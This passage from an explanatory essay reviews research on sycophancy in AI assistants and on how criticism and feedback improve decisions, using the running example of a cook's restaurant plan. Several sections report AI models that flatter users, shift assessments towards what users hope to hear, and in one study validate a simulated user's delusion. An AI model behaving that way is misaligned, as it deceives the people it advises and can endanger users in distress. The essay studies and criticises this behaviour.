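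Researchers disagree about how far flattery and justified agreement can be separated inside a model. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study, presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, that found distinct internal patterns for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one without noticeably changing the other two. Ma and colleagues found much more overlap between yielding to pressure and responding to evidence. Of the 50 artificial neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on the misconception questions, between 32 and 45 were shared by both, depending on the model.

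Part of that overlap may come from the way Ma and colleagues measured it. They compared each model's activity after a second message with its activity when there was no second message. Activity that any second message would trigger would therefore count towards both behaviours. The losses after training do not depend on this measurement, so the trade-off is real for these models even if its cause is uncertain.

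Ma and colleagues also tried removing the shared part of the two patterns before intervening. With this change, 10 of the 36 settings corrected more errors without yielding more often, up from 5. They call the gains modest, and they tested the method only on the misconception questions.

### Instructions and rewording

An instruction is the easiest remedy, because a developer or user can add one without changing the model, but its wording matters a great deal. One of the instructions in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) begins "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user." A model that followed it literally would discount the cook's count of passers-by along with her enthusiasm. The other instruction tells the model not to agree with a statement solely because the user made it, which is closer to the behaviour wanted.

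*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compared two kinds of instruction on six models. Telling a model not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy moderately but sometimes increased it. Teaching models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy down to nearly zero without making them less responsive to genuine evidence. In the cook's case, the assistant would consider how it would score the same plan from someone who hoped it was bad. This amounts to running the paired test within a single reply, which may be why it doesn't teach the model to distrust users in general.

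Plain instructions to disagree can also make an assistant less popular, as happened with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version. Bhalla and Gligorić found that sycophancy increased with how committed the user sounded, so a user can reduce it by sounding less certain, without changing the assistant's manner. The cook should get a more independent answer to "Is this street busy enough at noon?" than to "I'm certain this street is busy enough at noon."

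Phrasing a request as a question doesn't necessarily hide the answer the user hopes for. The title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how such tag questions affect 106 models, is grammatically a question but makes the hoped-for answer obvious. Rewording can also remove too much. If the cook counted 40 people at noon but asks only whether the street is busy, the assistant doesn't get her best evidence. She should include the count without saying what she hopes it means.

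### Does a warm assistant have to be a flatterer?

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested what happens when developers train models to sound kinder. Their work first appeared as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They trained the models on replies rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, with every fact and the core content unchanged.

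The warmer models nevertheless became less accurate and more sycophantic. This is troubling because the instructions tried to change only the tone. One possible explanation is that people who write to comfort a friend often soften or omit bad news, so a model trained to produce comforting language may also learn to do the same. The *Nature* title makes the more cautious claim that warmth training "can" have these effects.

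Some measures of sycophancy, however, also count good listening as sycophantic. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to make them more receptive, for example by first showing that the speaker had listened. A test of social sycophancy classed almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive than before. "I can see why you love this street, but I wouldn't sign the lease" would probably count as validating, even though it gives the cook the criticism she needs.

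Training a model to do well on such a test might remove the first half of that sentence and leave the assessment unchanged. Losing those words would matter if the cook then stopped reading. To learn whether warmth has affected the advice, a tester should compare what the warm and neutral versions recommend, and separately count how often each gets facts wrong. The lower accuracy that Ibrahim and her co-authors report is therefore stronger evidence of harm than a higher score for validation would be.

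### Written rules and independent tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against flattery. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, stated that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It allowed an assistant to sympathise with the user's view but not to change its own just to agree. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rules out flattery and says Claude should be tactful without being dishonest. These rules closely match the first condition, but testing is needed to establish whether the models follow them.

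Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* reports that psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London tested an extreme case by creating a simulated user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. They gave Lee's messages to five models, at the start of a conversation and after long exchanges. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell into the high-risk group, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. When Lee suspected that a malevolent being was in the mirror, GPT-4o validated the idea.

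Luke Nicholls, who led the study, concludes that such failures are preventable and not inherent in the technology. The differences between models support this, although the study had not yet been peer reviewed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence. These tests concern users in distress, and a model that learns to recognise a delusion can still tell the cook that her forecast looks great. Developers would need to publish paired tests of ordinary advice before anyone could judge how well their assistants follow the rules.

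### Incentives and regulation

Developers have some reason to keep a little flattery, since people in experiments often chose agreeable assistants and rated them highly. They also have reasons to limit it. OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits after reports linked suicides and killings to long conversations with GPT-4o, which the company has since withdrawn. The reports do not establish that the model caused the deaths.

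Competition may limit flattery, because users who find an assistant fawning can switch to another, but it should work best where they quickly see the results of its advice, which is also where they least need an honest adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery and no clear rise in sycophancy among newer models, which gives some support to the view that competition already keeps flattery in check. But competition favours the qualities that users can recognise and like. A firm that uses an assistant to write software will notice when the program fails, and can then switch. The cook has to wait much longer for results, and even then she may blame the street rather than the advice.

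In December 2025, attorneys-general from 42 American states wrote to developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for stronger safeguards and warning of legal action (Singh, 2026, *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*). Such a threat gives developers most reason to prevent the worst cases, such as encouraging a delusion, because those are the ones that end up in court.

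A rule against flattery in everyday advice would need a definition that a court or auditor could apply. A ban on validating language would prohibit kind responses as well as flattering ones, and a quota of disagreements would encourage pointless objections. Regulators could instead require developers to publish how much their models' assessments change with the user's hopes, and how much they change with good and bad evidence. Developers could still choose their models' tone, but they could also train the models to pass any fixed set of test questions, so auditors would have to keep writing new ones.

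## Giving criticism that improves decisions

An honest assessment helps only if the person who receives it uses it, and people who learn how well they are doing often improve less than one would expect. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled experiments on this question. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) reports that this analysis covered 131 studies with over 12,000 participants and found an average gain of 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 65% of those who did not. But about a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people performed worse with feedback than without it.

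Kluger and DeNisi explained the failures by whether feedback directs people's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. Feedback became less effective as attention moved away from the task and towards the self. In a later article, *Feedback Interventions*, they suggest that thinking about oneself uses up mental resources that the task needs. If someone tells the cook that her forecast leaves out rainy days, she will think about rain, but if he tells her that she has never been good with numbers, she will think about whether that is true. "You're a natural" also turns her attention to herself, so on this theory even sincere praise can do harm.

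The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the failures. Kluger and DeNisi compared studies that used different kinds of feedback, and those studies may have differed in other ways too. They also found that the results depended on poorly understood characteristics of the task.

### How much information the feedback contains

Wisniewski and colleagues analysed 994 effects from 435 studies in education, with about 61,000 participants. The average gain was 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Of all the effects, 17% were negative, about half the share Kluger and DeNisi found. The two analyses share some studies, so they are not independent. The later one also compares feedback by how much it tells the learner.

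| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Correction, such as marking an answer wrong and giving the right one | 238 | 0.46 |
| Correction plus help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 |

The gain of 0.99 is probably too high. The average gain was 0.42 in studies with a control group, compared with 0.63 in studies that only compared learners before and after. Journal articles also reported larger gains than dissertations, which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished.

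Kluger and DeNisi warn against directing people's attention towards themselves, but helping them manage it is compatible with this warning. Advice to check every forecast against a bad week gives the cook something to do differently, unlike a remark about her talent. Wisniewski and colleagues also found that 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and that most of these came from rewards and punishments.

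Experienced professionals seem to gain much less from feedback than students do. Many health services monitor what clinicians do and report it to them. *Methods used to design audit and feedback interventions to change clinical practice* cites a typical improvement of 2.7 percentage points in how often clinicians do what the programme recommends, with the middle half of results between 0 and 8.6. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce unnecessary care and found an odds ratio of 0.82. If 20% of patients were receiving an unnecessary treatment, feedback would on average cut that to about 17%. But the results varied so much that a new programme could plausibly bring the figure to anywhere between 11% and 26%. The cook is an adult with a business to run, so classroom gains may be a poor guide to what criticism would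 do for her.

### AI critics in meetings

A manager can ask an AI system to raise objections that her staff would rather not raise. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in 2024 with groups that had to predict risks. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that it could improve decisions "under the right conditions".

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested a similar system in groups with unequal power. They put 48 Koreans into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Their instructions favoured stability, while the junior's favoured ambitious choices, so the junior was likely to disagree with them. Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote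 and another 20 choosing a business partner. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling able to speak freely) | 5.38 | 5.65 | No |
| Satisfaction with the discussion | 5.10 | 5.55 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 5.31 | 5.89 | Yes |
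| Mental workload | 3.93 | 4.12 | No |

The experiment did not measure whether the groups made better decisions. Neither task had a correct answer, and Lee and colleagues scored the quality of the outcome using the participants' own ratings. People can be pleased with a bad decision, especially after a lively discussion. One junior said the AI had made him feel less alone in disagreeing, much as an ally did for Asch's participants. A senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

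In a larger trial that measured accuracy, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about three candidates for a university post. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. The system sent a message only when it rated the message likely enough to help. The AI never saw the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply reveal the answer.

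All three members voted for the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%) and in 52 of the 92 with it (57%). Whether the AI addressed the whole group or wrote to each member privately made no difference to this result. The improvement is statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), but it does not show that the devil's advocacy worked, because the AI also summarised and prompted.

Some of the gain may also come from groups agreeing more often rather than judging better. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, right or wrong. Suppose that 60% of the groups without AI were unanimous, and that 54% of those unanimous groups were right. The reported odds ratio of about 4 would then imply that 86% of groups with AI were unanimous. If 54% of those had also been right,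 the success rate with AI would have been 47%, and more frequent agreement alone would account for over half of the improvement.

Each member's information also favoured a different candidate, so the groups already had plenty to disagree about, and one member had reason to favour the right answer from the start. A devil's advocate should matter most when everyone favours the same wrong option, which this trial did not test.

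Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, got a less encouraging result from an even larger trial. They asked 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event, again with a hidden profile. Some groups had GPT-4o or a person to guide the discussion, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had no help. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor the human guide significantly improved the final decision. Córdova and colleagues think their AI may have succeeded because it adapted its messages to specific problems in the discussion. They also used a newer model and a different task, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

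### Always taking the other side

An AI that opposes whatever a person believes can make their judgements less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Some heard a single AI argue for one side. When it argued against their initial belief, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. When the AI agreed with them, accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. The sample was small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

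Suppose a person's first belief is right with probability *a*. She drops a wrong belief with probability *w* after hearing the case against it, and a right one with probability *r*. If an AI always opposes her,

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *r*.

If the cook is as easy to talk out of a right belief as a wrong one, opposition lowers her accuracy whenever she is right more than half the time. If she is right 62.8% of the time, she would have to be at least 1.7 times as likely to drop a wrong belief as a right one for opposition to help. In the number game that Batista and Griffiths ran, nearly everyone's first guess was wrong, so contradicting people could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. The cook's friends and her assistant don't know in advance whether her beliefs are mostly right or, like those first guesses, mostly wrong.

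People in the COVID-19 experiment who heard two AIs argue opposite sides became more accurate than those who heard a single AI, were better calibrated, and abandoned fewer correct beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title gives its main conclusion, uses a related method. In one version, a person discusses a question with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of two opposing statements, in three rounds of at most 50 words. An assigned advocate is less dangerous here because an opponent answers it. An assistant could likewise give the cook the best case for signing the lease and the best case against it.

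### Is an AI's objection authentic dissent?

Nemeth and colleagues found that, among people, authentic dissent prompts better thinking than an appointed devil's advocate does. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents* points to one possible reason: people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. The role can also strain their relationships with colleagues. An AI may have neither problem, but listeners may still discount its objections because objecting is its assigned role. This may be why the senior began to ignore Lee and colleagues' AI.

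It is unclear whether an AI model believes anything, but a user can ask the more practical question of whether the assistant would have made the same objection if she had expressed no opinion, or the opposite one. A system instructed to attack the group's favourite would not, so its objection adds no information beyond its arguments. An assistant that raises the same problem whoever owns the plan is closer to an authentic dissenter, because its objection depends on the plan.

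It is unclear whether people respond to an AI's dissent as they would to an authentic dissenter's, but an existing design could help to settle the question. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants heard arguments from "an advisor" without learning whether it was a person or an AI. The advisers' positions were assigned at random, and the human advisers argued against their own earlier answer in 48% of trials. Researchers could use such trials to compare how arguments people believed and arguments they did not believe affect accuracy, and see which effect the AI's arguments more closely match.

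Researchers could test the effect of the role itself by using an objection that a model produces both when asked for its assessment and when told to object. They would tell half the participants that the objection was the model's assessment and the other half that it was an assigned counterargument. Both descriptions would be true, and both groups would read the same words. If the second group made worse decisions, the label would be the cause.

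### One plan, three replies

Suppose the cook asks an assistant to comment on her plan before she signs the lease. She expects to open 22 days a month, make 9 euros on each lunch and have fixed costs of 12,000 euros a month. She counted 400 passers-by at noon one Friday, when there was a market in the street, and expects one in five to come in. That would mean 80 lunches a day and a monthly profit of 3,840 euros.

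A reply that praises her might begin, "What a wonderful idea! Your passion will make this place a success." This praise directs her attention to herself and gives her no information about the restaurant. Feedback with so little content has shown small benefits at best.

A reply from someone who opposes every plan might read: "Restaurants are a terrible risk. Don't do it." It may be right, but she can't learn anything about her own plan from a verdict that never varies. If her plan is sound, the reply can only do harm.

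A more useful reply would work with her figures:

> The weakest part of the plan is the forecast of 80 lunches a day. It rests on a single market day and on a guess that one passer-by in five will come in. You need to sell 61 lunches a day to cover your costs. If only one in ten comes in, you will sell 40 and lose about 4,100 euros a month. I wouldn't sign yet. I would first run a stall on the same street for a week when there is no market. If you sell 70 lunches a day there, I would consider the forecast reasonable.

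Research supports some features of this reply, but mostly from other settings.

| What the reply does | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the forecast and not the cook's abilities | Kluger and DeNisi's finding about attention to the self | Comes from comparing different studies |
| Explains the problem and the next step | The large gains from detailed feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis | Comes from education |
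| Sends her to collect new figures | People learned more from unbiased examples than from contradiction in Batista and Griffiths's number game | Not tested on real plans |
| Picks out one assumption instead of listing every fault | None | Apparently untested |
| Says what result would change the verdict | None | Apparently untested |

Naming a single assumption and stating a threshold are both untested, but there are reasons to expect them to help. A cook who reads a list of ten faults can refute the weakest and feel that she has dealt with the criticism. A stated threshold lets her check the assistant as well as the plan. If the stall sells 75 lunches a day and the assistant still objects without giving a new reason, she will know that its objection never depended on sales. But an assistant that names only one assumption may choose the wrong one and distract her from a worse problem, such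 as a clause in the lease. Researchers could test each feature by giving people replies with and without it and comparing their forecasts with actual sales.

### Before or after the user has taken a position

If the cook tells the assistant her forecast first, its estimate may lean towards hers, but if she hears its estimate first, she may never form her own. She can avoid both problems by writing down her forecast, giving the assistant only her evidence, and then comparing the two numbers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves decisions made with AI.

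Once people have committed to an answer, they may resist correction for fear of looking foolish. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer when an AI they knew to be 85% accurate disagreed with it. When the researcher made participants more concerned about their image, they followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their score fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. A fall of that size would make sense if the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time, since 4.5% × (0.85 − 0.25) = 2.7%. A manager may therefore accept a correction more readily in private than in front of her staff, although private messages worked no better than public ones in Córdova and colleagues' trial.

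The wording of an objection can make people more willing to consider it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a moral judgement and then read AI-generated arguments against it. The researchers told them that the AI had not found their judgement wrong and had prepared counterarguments for either answer. This probably makes people less defensive, but it also tells them that the AI would have objected whatever they had decided, so they have only the arguments to go by. That is fair if the AI has no view of its own, but an assistant that thinks the forecast is wrong would mislead the cook by presenting its objection this way.

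*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of scientists who review papers, cites research in which people often took supportive or optional suggestions better than direct corrections. The cook may therefore take "You might count again on a Tuesday" better than "Your count is wrong". But if she likes the suggestion and then ignores it, it has not improved her decision, so researchers need to record whether she counts again.

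### Requests for reassurance and users in distress

Sometimes the cook wants comfort instead of an assessment. Suppose she has signed the lease and, the night before she opens, asks the assistant to tell her that everything will be fine. She can no longer act on criticism of the street, but she can still order less fish for the first week, so the assistant might mention that. It can also comfort her with facts, such as a good week at the stall, without promising success. If she makes the same request before signing, reassurance could push her into the decision, so the assistant should tell her about the weak forecast even though she hasn't asked. Researchers have not yet compared these replies. An assistant also often can't tell what the user has already decided without asking.

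The trials of feedback and AI critics described here mostly involved people working on a task, so they provide little evidence about people in distress. Someone who is ashamed of a failing business may take any criticism of it as criticism of herself, and Kluger and DeNisi would expect feedback to do the most harm in that case. If she writes that she no longer wants to live, the assistant should set the forecast aside and help her reach emergency services or someone she trusts. If she believes that the landlord is sending her messages through the street lamps, agreeing with her is dangerous, but a list of counterarguments may not help. The tests with Lee, a simulated user, examined what the models wrote and cannot show which replies help a real person. An assistant can still acknowledge that she is frightened without confirming the belief, and encourage her to talk to a doctor or someone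 close to her.
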